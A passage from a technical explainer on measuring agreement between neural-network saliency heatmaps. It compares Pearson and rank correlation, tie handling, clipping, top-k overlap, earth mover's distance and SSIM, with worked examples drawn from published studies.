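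In bell-shaped data with no outliers, removing the 20% of points with the most extreme values of one variable would lower a correlation of 0.62 to about 0.46, so a drop from 0.62 to 0.50 is not a sign of outliers. Removing only the most extreme 1% would lower a correlation of 0.70 to about 0.69. If removing 1% of a heatmap's cells lowers r from 0.70 to 0.40, those few cells produced much of the correlation.

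The last check is whether the extreme cells recur at the same place across images. This involves counting, for each network, how often each position holds the highest cell in a heatmap. With 1,000 images and a 14 by 14 grid, each position would hold it about five times if the peaks fell at random. If one corner holds it 300 times, the cause is almost certainly the network or the attribution method rather than the images. A cluster at the centre is harder to interpret, because many subjects are there.

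Checking whether peaks recur at the same positions across images can reveal border artefacts, but not the outlier tokens of vision transformers, because these appear in plain areas, whose positions vary from image to image. To detect these tokens, the researcher can check whether the peaks fall on featureless background and whether the tokens there have unusually large norms. If a version of the network with registers exists, comparing its heatmaps with the original's would also help.

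### What studies of real heatmaps show

No published study appears to have measured how much a few extreme cells change r between two networks' heatmaps. The closest evidence comes from studies that report both Pearson and Spearman correlations, since Spearman correlation limits how much any one cell can affect the result.

In the data-augmentation study, Dorneles and colleagues found that Pearson correlations between the baseline network's heatmaps and those of the augmented networks were lower on average than Spearman correlations. The median was below 0.5 for both measures and every type of augmentation. Peaks in different places could explain the gap between the two measures, because they lower r but hardly affect the ranks of the other cells. The networks' highest-scoring areas did overlap less as the researchers narrowed them from the top 20% of cells to the top 5%, although smaller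 areas also overlap less by chance. A curved relation between the two sets of scores would also lower r, and the researchers did not distinguish between these explanations.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* instead found that rank correlation fell more steeply than Pearson correlation when the researchers replaced the weights of the network's final classification layer with random ones. The Pearson correlation between the old and new heatmaps was itself below 0.5. A few patches that kept their high scores after the change could explain why it stayed above the rank correlation, but the researchers did not look for them.

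Recomputing r for every pair of heatmaps without the top 1% of cells would show whether a few extreme cells determine the result in either study. This would take little extra computation because the heatmaps already exist.

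## Rank correlation and when it serves better

Spearman correlation ranks the cells in each heatmap by score and ignores the distances between scores. The highest cell gets the top rank whether its score is twice the next one or a thousand times as large, so a single peak can't dominate the result. For the same reason, it can miss strong agreement about a small region.

### From scores to ranks

The nine-cell heatmaps A and B from the earlier worked example contain several equal scores, so they show how ranking deals with ties:

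1. Sort the scores of heatmap A from lowest to highest: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 5.
2. Number the positions from 1 to 9.
3. Give equal scores the average of their positions. The five zeros occupy positions 1 to 5, so each gets rank 3. The two ones occupy positions 6 and 7, so each gets 6.5. The 2 gets rank 8 and the 5 gets rank 9.
4. Rank heatmap B separately in the same way.
5. Compute Pearson correlation from the ranks.

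The mean rank is 5 in both heatmaps, so the last column multiplies each cell's two deviations from 5:

| Cell | A | Rank in A | B | Rank in B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6.5 | −3 |
| 3 | 1 | 6.5 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 (centre) | 5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 6.5 | 1 | 6.5 | 2.25 |
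| 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The products add up to 37.25 and the squared deviations to 49.5 in each heatmap, so ρ = 37.25/49.5, or about 0.75, compared with 0.90 for Pearson's r. The centre cell now supplies 43% of the numerator instead of 67%. Cells 2 and 3 matter more because a step from 0 to 1 changes a cell's rank by 3.5, while a step from 2 to 5 changes it by only 1.

Many textbooks give a shortcut, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between a cell's two ranks. It is exact only when no scores are tied. Here it gives 0.80 instead of 0.75.

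Kendall's tau (τ) is another rank correlation. It takes every pair of cells and checks whether both heatmaps put the two cells in the same order. Without ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

If no pairs are tied, a τ of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs are in the same order in both heatmaps and 25% are in opposite order. The worked example has 36 pairs, of which 19 are in the same order, 1 is in opposite order and 16 are tied in at least one heatmap. A version called τ-b corrects for ties by dividing by the geometric mean of the numbers of untied pairs in each heatmap, instead of by the total number of pairs. Each heatmap has 25 untied pairs, so τ-b is (19 − 1)/25, or 0.72.

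Kendall's τ is usually closer to zero than Spearman's ρ. For bell-shaped data with an r of 0.8, ρ is 0.79 and τ is 0.59, so their values are not comparable. Kendall's τ is defined by comparing pairs of cells, and a 224 by 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs, although algorithms based on sorting avoid checking each one. The two coefficients have similar strengths and weaknesses, and studies of heatmaps mostly use Spearman's.

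### Why an extreme patch has little effect

In a heatmap without ties, the highest rank is always less than √3, or 1.73, standard deviations above the mean rank. One cell can therefore contribute at most 3/n to ρ. In a 224 by 224 image, a raw score can be up to 224 standard deviations above the mean, so one cell can contribute almost all of r.

The effect of a larger patch is also easy to calculate. Suppose a share p of the cells scores above all the others in both heatmaps, and the order of the cells is otherwise unrelated. Express the ranks as fractions between 0 and 1, with a mean of ½. The patch's ranks are on average (1 − p)/2 above that mean, and the other ranks are on average p/2 below it. The covariance is

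p × [(1 − p)/2]² + (1 − p) × (p/2)² = p(1 − p)/4.

Evenly spread ranks have a variance of 1/12, so

ρ = 3p(1 − p).

This formula does not include the patch's height. The previous section's patch covers 1/196 of the image and has a q of 1. If the backgrounds are unrelated, the patch raises Pearson correlation from 0 to 0.5 but Spearman correlation only to 0.015.

If the backgrounds have a Pearson correlation of 0.4, as they did there, and their scores are bell-shaped, their Spearman correlation is 0.38. Adding the patch then gives:

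| The patch is | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme in both heatmaps, with the same sign | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Extreme in both heatmaps, with opposite signs | −0.30 | 0.36 |
| Extreme in one heatmap, at the mean in the other | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| In a different place in each heatmap | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Spearman correlation hardly changes, which is desirable if the patch is an artefact, such as an outlier token in a vision transformer. A patch with opposite signs would have to cover about 10% of the image to reduce ρ to zero, however extreme its scores.

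### When ranks miss a shared hot region

Now suppose the patch is the evidence. Both networks give very high scores, at a height of 10, to the same 5% of cells, and the rest of each heatmap is unrelated noise. Then q is 0.05 × 10² = 5, so Pearson correlation is 5/6, or 0.83. Spearman correlation is 3 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.14. Most people would say these heatmaps agree almost completely, but judging by ρ, they seem nearly unrelated.

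Increasing the height to 1,000 would bring r close to 1 and leave ρ at 0.14. Only a larger region raises ρ:

| Share of cells in the shared region | Pearson's r (height 10) | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.75 |

Ranking spaces the cells evenly, so the order of the unimportant cells counts as much as the order of the important ones. Swapping the 1st and 1,000th cells has the same effect on the ranks as swapping the 30,000th and 30,999th. If a heatmap is meant to pick out a few places, most of ρ comes from differences that nobody would interpret. Kendall's τ has the same problem and would be about 0.10 in the 5% example.

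Averaging the scores over blocks of cells before ranking can help by removing much of the noise that determines the order of the background cells. Some versions of Kendall's τ also give more weight to pairs that include a high-ranking cell. Neither is needed if the question is only whether the hottest regions coincide, since top-k overlap measures that directly.

Spearman correlation is more useful when moderate scores carry information too. For example, a network that judges the condition of a whole landscape may use evidence from most of the image. Spearman correlation also suits heatmaps whose scores rise together but not in proportion. If one heatmap's scores are normally distributed and centered on zero, and the other's are the cubes of those scores, Pearson's r is 0.77, but Spearman's ρ is 1 because the order is identical.

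### Tied zeros in Grad-CAM heatmaps

The 5% example assumed that every background cell had a slightly different score. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so large areas of its heatmaps can be exactly tied. If the background in the example were zero in both heatmaps, ρ would be above 0.99 instead of 0.14. Spearman correlation can therefore be low or nearly perfect depending on differences too faint to see in a plot.

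Suppose that two heatmaps are zero in exactly the same cells, which make up a share z of the image, and that their positive scores are unrelated. With average ranks for the ties,

ρ = 3z/(1 + z + z²).

The next table compares this with Pearson correlation when the standard deviation of the positive scores equals their mean:

| Share of cells that are zero | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|
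| 50% | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| 95% | 0.49 | 1.00 |

In such heatmaps, ρ mainly measures whether the non-zero areas coincide. It depends very little on whether both networks assign the highest saliency to the same parts of those areas.

Ties also weaken rank correlation's protection against extreme cells. If each heatmap has only two distinct scores, its ranks are a linear function of its scores, so r and ρ are identical. For example, if each heatmap has a single non-zero cell, both coefficients are 1 when those cells coincide and almost 0 when they don't.

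Software that mishandles ties can seriously distort a rank correlation. A common shortcut sorts the cells and numbers them in order, which gives tied cells different ranks based on their position in the list. Because both heatmaps list their cells in the same order, this creates false agreement. For two unrelated heatmaps in which 80% of the cells are zero, scattered independently, ρ would be about 0.41 instead of 0. Checking that all zeros receive the same rank takes one line of code.

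*Disentangling Visual Transformers* reports a related problem with A-ViT, a transformer that discards image patches as it runs. Each patch's score is the layer at which A-ViT discards it, so many patches are tied. When the researchers ranked the patches to test the heatmaps, sorting favoured those in the top left corner, so they added a little random noise to the scores to break the ties. This removes the positional bias but works poorly for a correlation, because it randomises the order of tied values. In the table's 80% example, randomising the order of the empty cells would reduce ρ from 0.98 to 0.48.

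Leaving out the cells that are zero in both heatmaps can make unrelated heatmaps look negatively correlated. Suppose each heatmap gives the same positive score to a random 20% of the cells and zero to the rest. The true correlation is zero. Once the shared zeros are removed, most of the remaining cells are high in one heatmap and zero in the other, and both coefficients fall to −0.80. It is better to keep every cell, use average ranks and report the share of tied cells.

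### Ranking signed scores

Ranking the cells of a signed heatmap by value puts the strongest evidence for the output at the top, the strongest evidence against it at the bottom, and cells with little effect in the middle. Ranking by absolute value instead puts strong evidence of both kinds at the top.

Suppose two networks agree that 5% of the cells are strong evidence for the output and another 5% are strong evidence against it, while the other cells contain noise. Spearman correlation is about 0.27 for both signed scores and absolute values. If one network reverses the sign of all its strong evidence, the correlation becomes −0.27 for signed scores but stays at 0.27 for absolute values. As with Pearson correlation, absolute values show only whether the networks use the same cells.

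Ranking can also hide a disagreement about a single important region. In the earlier wolf example, where the networks disagreed only about the snow, the Pearson correlation was −0.82. The Spearman correlation is −0.05, because the networks' agreement on the order of the other patches almost cancels their disagreement about the snow.

Researchers who want to compare the strength of saliency scores regardless of sign have to take absolute values before ranking. Taking them afterward changes nothing, since all ranks are positive.

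### Studies that used both coefficients on heatmaps

Dorneles and colleagues made the most extensive comparison in their study of data augmentation. They used EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional network, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Their seven kinds of augmentation were geometric changes such as rotation and shearing, pasting in part of another image, random colour and brightness changes, elastic distortion, contrast equalization, blurring, and random cropping. For each image, they averaged the correlations with the baseline's heatmap over the three random seeds.

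The median correlations were below 0.5, but many images had correlations above 0.5 and many had negative ones. Pearson correlations were lower on average than Spearman correlations, so Dorneles and colleagues concluded that the heatmaps were more similar in the order of their scores than in a linear relation.

Tied zeros could also produce that gap, as could peaks in different places or a curved relation. Reporting how many cells were zero in both heatmaps would help separate these explanations.

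Each heatmap explained its own network's prediction, so the two heatmaps for an image could explain different classes. That was probably not the main reason for the low correlations. When Dorneles and colleagues divided the images by whether both networks, one or neither had predicted the correct class, the distributions of all their measures changed very little.

A more important limitation is that the study had only one baseline network. A second network trained on the ordinary data with another random seed would have shown how much the heatmaps vary without augmentation. The augmented networks also trained on 90,000 images instead of 45,000, for the same number of passes through the data, so some of their difference from the baseline may come from longer training.

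The distributions looked similar for all seven augmentations, so the choice of coefficient made little difference when comparing them. Dorneles and colleagues then checked whether different augmentations changed the heatmaps on the same images. For each pair of augmentations, they correlated the image-by-image results of eight measures, including r and ρ. The pair of blurring and elastic distortion was among the four most similar on seven of the eight measures, while the pair of blurring and pasting was among the four least similar on all eight. Choosing Pearson or Spearman correlation does not change these groupings, although the differences between pairs were small.

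*Disentangling Visual Transformers* found a gap in the other direction, with rank correlation falling more steeply than Pearson correlation when the researchers randomized the final classification layer. Both correlations levelled off as the researchers went on to randomize earlier layers.

The network's design may explain this. It represents each patch as a list of numbers, which its final layer turns into a score, so replacing only that layer leaves the lists unchanged. A patch whose list contains large numbers will tend to get a large positive or negative score from any final layer, so some patches could keep extreme scores while the order of the others changes. The paper calls both measures "absolute" correlations, which could refer to the scores or to the coefficients. If it refers to the scores, patches that stayed extreme but changed sign would still count as agreement.

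Some researchers use rank correlation without Pearson. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) compared attribution maps from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, with maps from versions of CLIP trained to resist small malicious changes to the input. It reported Spearman correlation together with top-k overlap, which can detect a shared hot region that Spearman correlation misses.

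### Pearson correlation of average ranks

Ranking can also prevent a few images from dominating an average. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, introduced a method called OSCAR that compares what networks typically focus on across a set of images. It has four steps:

1. Divide each heatmap into regions and average the scores in each region.
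2. Rank the regions within each image.
3. Take each region's median rank over all images.
4. Compute Pearson correlation between the median ranks from two networks.

An image with very large gradients has no more influence than any other, because ranking happens before the images are combined. Averaging over regions also makes the ranking of unimportant areas less noisy than it would be with single pixels.

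Pearson correlation on median ranks differs slightly from Spearman correlation, because median ranks need not be evenly spaced. If three regions have median ranks of 2.5, 2.6 and 4, Pearson correlation treats the first two as nearly equal. Spearman correlation would rank them again, making the gap between 2.5 and 2.6 as large as the gap between 2.6 and 4.

Achara and colleagues used this method to look for shortcuts. On photographs of faces, they compared a network that predicted hair colour with one that predicted gender. The hair-colour network's training data strongly linked hair colour with gender. The researchers used a linear fit to remove the part of each profile that could be predicted from the ranks of a reference network trained on more balanced data. The remaining parts had a correlation of about 0.96 for ResNet-50 and 0.85 for InceptionV3, another convolutional network.

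This method compares heatmaps only at the level of the whole set of images. It requires faces, organs or other subjects to appear in roughly the same place in each image. Two networks could have similar median ranks and still disagree on many individual images.

### Evidence from other attribution scores

Two further studies used both coefficients on scores other than saliency heatmaps. They show how the coefficients behave when a few values are very large, but not how much the two are likely to differ on heatmaps.

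Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, studied FLUX.1[schnell], a network that generates images from text. They split its internal activity into features, which are patterns that respond to particular content, and predicted how strongly each feature influences others. To test the predictions, they switched off one feature at a time and measured the change in the others. They did this for 86 graphs of connected features, with up to 870 pairs in each:

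| Type of feature that the graph explains | Median Pearson's r | Median Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Image features | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Text features | 0.76 | 0.56 |

Mazur and colleagues explain the gap with scatter plots of predicted and measured influence. A few pairs with strong influence lie close to a line and dominate Pearson correlation. Among pairs with weak or moderate influence, the measured effect can vary by a factor of ten or more for the same prediction, which lowers Spearman correlation. Two heatmaps that share a hot region on a noisy background show the same pattern.

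The predictions for image and text features are almost equally good when measured by r, but those for text are clearly worse when measured by ρ. A reader could rely on either set to find the strongest influences, but should be more careful with the text predictions when the order of the weaker influences matters.

In *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026) compared maps of a network's features with maps of gene activity in the same tissue. They tested eight networks trained on microscope images of tissue and three trained on ordinary images. For each of 52 cell types, they searched each network for the group of features that best followed that cell type's marker genes, penalizing groups that also followed other cell types.

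With Pearson correlation, the tissue networks scored 0.126 higher on average than the ordinary networks. With Spearman correlation, the gap shrank to 0.072. The order of the networks changed much less. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.82, so 50 of the 55 pairs of networks were in the same order.

Vilars and colleagues also used the coefficient to select the best match, so it determined which maps they compared. The groups chosen with Spearman correlation were active on a median of 5.1% of the tissue patches, compared with 1.7% for those chosen with Pearson. The researchers preferred Pearson because it favours groups that respond where a kind of cell is clearly present over groups that are mildly active across much of the tissue.

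However, their test does not isolate the effect of ranking, because they computed Pearson correlation on active patches and Spearman correlation on all patches. Some of the change may come from including the inactive patches. Using the same patches for both coefficients would have avoided this problem.

### Interpreting a gap between the two coefficients

For large samples of bell-shaped data, ρ is always slightly closer to zero than r, by at most 0.02, so a gap that small needs no explanation. A gap of 0.2 between ρ and r for a pair of heatmaps is a reason to look at the scatter plot.

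If r is much higher than ρ, the networks probably agree about a few extreme cells and much less about the rest. Recomputing r without the top 1% of cells tests this, although r can stay high if the shared region is larger than that. Which coefficient is more useful depends on where the extreme cells are. Pearson's r is the better summary of what the networks have in common if these cells cover the object or a shared shortcut, but ρ is closer to the agreement that matters if they are outlier tokens or border artefacts.

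A ρ well above r has several possible causes, which look different in a scatter plot:

- Peaks in different places produce dots far out along both axes. The networks broadly agree but differ in what they emphasize most.
- A curved relation produces dots along a bend. The networks order the cells similarly, but one network's scores rise faster at the top.
- Shared zeros put many dots at the origin. In that case, ρ may reflect the common empty area more than any agreement about the evidence.

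The coefficients can have opposite signs. In the patch example, r was −0.30 and ρ was 0.36 when one heatmap had extreme positive values in the patch and the other had extreme negative values there. Averaging the two coefficients would give about 0.03 and hide both the broad agreement and the sharp disagreement. Reporting both values, with the location of the patch, keeps that information.

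## Clipping, overlap and spatial measures

Rank correlation limits the influence of extreme cells by discarding magnitudes. Clipping keeps magnitudes but caps extreme values. Instead of computing a correlation, overlap measures test whether the highest-scoring cells in the two maps coincide, and spatial measures calculate how far apart those cells are. Each method fixes a particular problem but has its own weaknesses.

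### Clipping extreme scores

Clipping, which statisticians call winsorizing, caps the scores at a limit before the researcher computes r. A signed heatmap needs a lower limit too.

The earlier patch of 16 by 16 pixels shows the effect. It was 14 background standard deviations high, and the backgrounds had a correlation of 0.4. Clipping at 3 background standard deviations reduces q from 1 to 256 × 3²/50,176, or about 0.05:

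| The patch is | r before clipping | r after clipping at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme in both heatmaps, with the same sign | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Extreme in both heatmaps, with opposite signs | −0.30 | 0.34 |
| Extreme in one heatmap, at the mean in the other | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| In a different place in each heatmap | 0.20 | 0.38 |

All four values are now close to the background correlation. But if the patch is a real peak in both heatmaps, clipping hides agreement. In the earlier example, where both networks gave the same 5% of cells a height of 10 and the other cells were unrelated noise, clipping at 3 lowers r from 0.83 to 0.31.

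Many people set the limit at a percentile instead, which avoids estimating the background's standard deviation. This works only if the extreme cells make up a smaller share of the heatmap than the share being clipped. The patch covers 0.51% of the image, so clipping at the 99th percentile lowers the same-sign r to 0.42, but clipping at the 99.5th leaves it unchanged because the limit is then one of the patch's own values. If more than 99% of a Grad-CAM heatmap is zero, the 99th percentile is also zero, and clipping there erases the heatmap.

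A researcher who tries several limits and reports one can therefore get almost any value between 0.42 and 0.70 from the same pair. Fixing the limit before computing any correlations prevents this. It also helps to repeat the analysis at a stricter and a looser limit, such as the 95th and 99.9th percentiles, to see whether the choice matters. If r changes a lot, a small group of cells strongly affects it, and the report should give all three values.

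### Square roots and logarithms

A square-root or log transform compresses high scores gradually instead of clipping them. If a typical cell scores 1 and the peak scores 100, taking square roots reduces the peak to 10 times the typical score, and log(1 + x) reduces it to about 6.7 times.

The effect of log(1 + x) depends on the scale of the scores. If the researcher first rescales the heatmap so that its peak is 1 and a typical cell scores 0.01, the transform only reduces the ratio between them from 100 to about 70. With square roots, rescaling doesn't affect r, because it multiplies every square root by the same constant. With either transform, adding a constant to every score beforehand can change r. For signed heatmaps, researchers usually transform the absolute value and then restore the sign.

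### Percentage-bend and skipped correlation

Some correlation coefficients have protection against outliers built in. Pernet, Wilcox and Rousselet (2013), in *Robust Correlation Analyses*, tested two of them. The percentage-bend correlation treats each list separately. It reduces the influence of a chosen percentage of values, 20% in their tests, that lie farthest from the median, and then computes Pearson correlation. Skipped correlation uses the two lists together:

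1. Find the centre of the main cloud in the scatter plot, with a method that outliers barely affect.
2. Draw a line from the centre through each point, and project all the points onto each line.
3. Mark a point as an outlier if it lies too far out on any line, judged against the spread of the middle half of the points.
4. Remove the outliers and compute Pearson or Spearman correlation from the rest.

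Pernet and colleagues simulated unrelated lists and replaced 10% of the pairs with outliers about six standard deviations above the mean in both:

| Coefficient | Average value (true correlation 0) |
|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.77 |
| Percentage-bend | 0.28 |
| Spearman | 0.27 |
| Skipped Pearson | 0.02 |

The formulas from the previous two sections predict 0.78 for Pearson and 0.27 for Spearman. The percentage-bend correlation does no better than Spearman here because it limits extreme values in each list separately, so the outliers are still high in both. Skipped correlation removes the outliers, which is right if they are an artefact but wrong if they reflect a shortcut that both networks use.

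The result also depends on the rule for finding outliers. Schwarzkopf, De Haas and Rees (2012), in *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis*, objected that skipped correlation misses real relationships, produces false positives, and sometimes discards most of the data. Pernet and colleagues replied that the false positives came from a different outlier rule. In their simulations of ten unrelated pairs, one of them an outlier in a single variable, the rule in their software gave false positives 5% of the time, compared with 14% for a rule using the median absolute deviation. But they also found that on clean, bell-shaped data, skipped correlation detected real relationships up to 23 percentage points less often than Pearson correlation.

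The outlier rule can fail on sparse heatmaps. If 80% of the cells are zero in both Grad-CAM heatmaps, the middle half of the values in each has no spread, so the rule marks every nonzero cell as an outlier. Removing those cells leaves only zeros, and the correlation coefficient is undefined. Clipping at a limit chosen in advance is simpler and easier to explain, so it is usually the better choice for heatmaps.

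### Overlap of the highest-scoring cells

If only the peaks matter, top-k overlap measures their agreement directly. The researcher marks the k highest-scoring cells in each heatmap and counts the cells marked in both. Dividing by k gives the shared fraction s. Dividing by the number of cells marked in at least one heatmap gives the intersection over union, or IoU. The two are related by

IoU = s / (2 − s),

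so an IoU of 0.33 means that half of the marked cells coincide. How extreme the peaks are makes no difference.

Two unrelated heatmaps overlap by chance. If each has a share K of its cells marked at random, s is K on average and the IoU is about K/(2 − K), which is 0.11 when the top 20% of cells are marked. Rabbi and colleagues used this cut-off in their study of compressed networks. For LIME heatmaps from EfficientNet-B0, the average IoU with the original was 0.14 for the 8-bit copy and 0.13 for the 4-bit copy, only slightly above the 0.11 expected by chance.

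Subtracting the chance level makes different cut-offs easier to compare:

corrected overlap = (s − K) / (1 − K).

The corrected overlap is 0 at chance and 1 for full overlap, and it equals the Pearson correlation between the two grids of marked and unmarked cells. The 8-bit copy's IoU of 0.14 corresponds to an s of 0.25 and a corrected overlap of only 0.06.

Tan (2023), in *The Generalizability of Explanations*, reported overlap beside both correlations. Tan trained a network to predict LIME heatmaps of handwritten digits and compared the predictions with the real heatmaps. LIME's heatmaps are noisier when it uses fewer altered copies of the image:

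| Altered copies per image | Top-25% overlap | Corrected overlap | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 45% | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 51% | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

An overlap of 26% indicates almost no agreement, because the chance level is 25%. All the measures put the four settings in the same order, so any of them would have supported the same conclusion about the number of copies.

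Correlation and overlap can also diverge. When Rabbi and colleagues quantized VGG19 to 4 bits instead of 8, the correlation between LIME heatmaps from the original and the quantized copy fell from 0.96 to 0.83, while the IoU fell from 0.69 to 0.44. Despite the seemingly high r of 0.83, only about 61% of the top cells coincided at 4 bits, down from about 82% at 8 bits.

The main weakness of top-k overlap is its dependence on k. Suppose two heatmaps highlight the same 10% of the image, but their scores within that region and outside it are unrelated:

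| Cells marked | Shared fraction | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Top 5% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Top 10% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Top 20% | 0.56 | 0.20 |

The heatmaps agree perfectly on where the region is, but the overlap shows this only at the top 10% cut-off. Plotting the overlap at several cut-offs avoids relying on a single one.

If only 10% of a Grad-CAM heatmap's cells are positive, half of the cells in its top 20% are zeros. Software that chooses among these tied zeros by their position in the list creates false overlap, just as it creates false rank agreement.

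### Distance between highlighted places

Pearson, Spearman and top-k overlap compare each cell only with the cell at the same position, which is why moving a peak by one column reduced r from 1 to 0.05 in the three-by-three example. Earth mover's distance accounts for how far the peak moved.

Scale both heatmaps to add up to 1, and treat one as piles of earth and the other as the shape to build. Let fᵢⱼ be the amount moved from cell i to cell j, and dᵢⱼ the distance between them. Then

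EMD = the smallest possible value of Σ fᵢⱼdᵢⱼ

over all ways of turning the first heatmap into the second. Zero means that the heatmaps are identical. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) divides the result by the largest distance between two pixels, which puts it between 0 and 1. On a 14 by 14 grid, moving a single peak to the next cell gives 0.05 and moving it to the opposite corner gives 1. Pearson correlation is almost exactly zero in both cases.

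*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), on weather forecasting, uses the list of movements to map where saliency shifts when the input changes slightly. The same kind of map between two networks' heatmaps would show which regions have more saliency in one than in the other.

Bylinskii and colleagues point out that earth mover's distance can give a better score to a compromise between locations. Suppose network A's heatmap has three equal peaks at the corners of a triangle with sides of 10 cells. Its distance from a heatmap with a single peak at one corner is 6.7. Its distance from a heatmap with a single peak at the centre of the triangle is only 5.8, even though that peak misses all three corners.

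Scattered gaps also have little effect on earth mover's distance. In the deletion test by Bylinskii and colleagues, removing half of the above-average pixels lowered r from 1 to 0.70 but worsened earth mover's distance by only 3% of the difference between a perfect score and chance, because nearby pixels could fill the gaps.

A faint background can dominate the earth mover's distance. If 5% of the cells score 10 and the rest score 1, the highlighted cells hold only about a third of the total. Signed heatmaps require separate comparisons of the positive and negative parts, because the distance is defined only for non-negative values. Two images of 224 by 224 pixels allow 2.5 billion different movements between cells, so it makes sense to average the heatmaps down to a coarse grid first. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) considered the amount of computation when it tested several distances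 between explanations. It found that Dice, an overlap score, was unstable for small regions, and kept Spearman correlation.

### Blurring and locality-sensitive measures

Blurring both heatmaps before computing r is a cheaper way to tolerate small shifts. For a bell-shaped peak of width σ, blurring with a bell-shaped filter of width b changes the earlier formula for a shift of d pixels to

r ≈ exp[−d² / 4(σ² + b²)].

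With σ = 5 and d = 14, r is 0.14 without blurring, 0.68 with b = 10 and 0.89 with b = 20. The blur width b should match the misalignment the researcher considers harmless. A wide blur merges separate objects, and in a signed heatmap it cancels neighbouring positive and negative scores. Smoother heatmaps also reach high correlations by chance more often, so the comparison with mismatched images has to use the same blur.

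Blurring does not reliably reduce the effect of outliers. Averaging over 5 by 5 pixels spreads out an isolated peak, but if the background is pixel noise, it also shrinks the background's variance by a factor of 25, so the peak's weight relative to the background, q, stays the same.

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) studied how slight changes to an image affect its heatmap. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, they argue that rank correlation and top-k overlap penalize shifts of one or two pixels far too heavily. Under these measures, random noise seemed to disrupt heatmaps as badly as changes designed to disrupt them, even when the highlighted pixels stayed on the same object.

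Kamath and colleagues' alternative, LENS, counts a top cell as matched if any top cell of the other heatmap lies within w pixels horizontally and vertically. This gives two numbers, the share of A's top cells that lie near one of B's and the share of B's that lie near one of A's. For one photograph of a flower, the ordinary overlap between the top 1,000 pixels before and after an attack was 0.14. With w = 1, the two shares were 0.37 and 0.25, and with w = 2 they were 0.62 and 0.40. For rank correlation, they average the scores over the same square windows before ranking them.

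The complaint about small shifts is sound, but unrelated heatmaps can score very high on the new overlap measure by chance. On a 224 by 224 image, 1,000 randomly scattered pixels cover 2% of the area, but with w = 3, the windows around them cover about 62%. Two unrelated heatmaps with scattered peaks would therefore score about 0.62 on the new measure, compared with 0.02 on ordinary overlap. On ImageNet photographs with added noise, plain gradients from a ResNet-50 scored 0.79 on the new measure and 0.38 on ordinary overlap. Because the chance levels can differ so much, the 0.79 is not clearly stronger evidence of agreement than the 0.38.

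In a survey also run by Kamath and colleagues, 70% of responses agreed with LENS and 30% with ordinary overlap. A response counted for ordinary overlap only if the person preferred the original heatmap to the altered one. Responses that the two were the same, that both were relevant but different, or that the altered one was preferable all counted for LENS. The survey suggests that people often accept shifted heatmaps, but it doesn't show which value of w matches their judgment.

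### Local structure

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares the heatmaps one small window at a time and averages the results, as *A Family of Divergence Measures for Evaluating the Reconstruction Quality* (2026) sets out. For one window with means x̄ and ȳ, variances sₓ² and s_y², and covariance sₓy,

SSIM = (2x̄ȳ + C₁)(2sₓy + C₂) / [(x̄² + ȳ² + C₁)(sₓ² + s_y² + C₂)].

The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. If they are negligible, SSIM is the product of three factors: one for similar means, one for similar spreads, and Pearson's r within the window. It equals 1 only if the heatmaps are identical in every window. Doubling every score in one of two identical heatmaps leaves r at 1 but reduces SSIM to 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.64, so the heatmaps need a common scale before SSIM is computed.

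An extreme cell affects only the windows that contain it. With the common 11 by 11 pixel window, the 16 by 16 patch touches about 1.5% of the windows in a 224 by 224 image. But if the researcher divides each heatmap by its maximum, a peak affects windows across the whole heatmap because it shrinks all the other values.

The constants in SSIM are usually C₁ = (0.01R)² and C₂ = (0.03R)², where R is the range of possible scores. Leaving R at 1 for raw gradients can make SSIM far too high. For example, if the scores in a window average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.001, two exactly opposite patterns get an SSIM of 0.996, because C₂ is far larger than the variances. Windows that are empty in both heatmaps also raise the overall score, because they count as perfect agreement. If 80% of the windows are empty in both, two heatmaps that highlight different places can score about 0.8.

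The window size must also suit the heatmap's original resolution. When software enlarges a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM heatmap to 224 by 224 pixels, each original cell becomes 32 pixels wide, so an 11-pixel window mostly contains interpolated values.

Some papers give the SSIM formula without a window and apply it to whole heatmaps, which makes SSIM close to Pearson correlation with penalties for different means and spreads. Rabbi and colleagues give the formula this way, and their average SSIM was always below r by at most 0.07, so it added little to their comparison.

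### Cosine similarity on non-negative heatmaps

Because cosine similarity doesn't subtract the means, any overlap between non-negative heatmaps raises it. How much depends on how concentrated the heatmaps are. If the standard deviation of each heatmap is c times its mean,

cosine = (1 + rc²) / (1 + c²).

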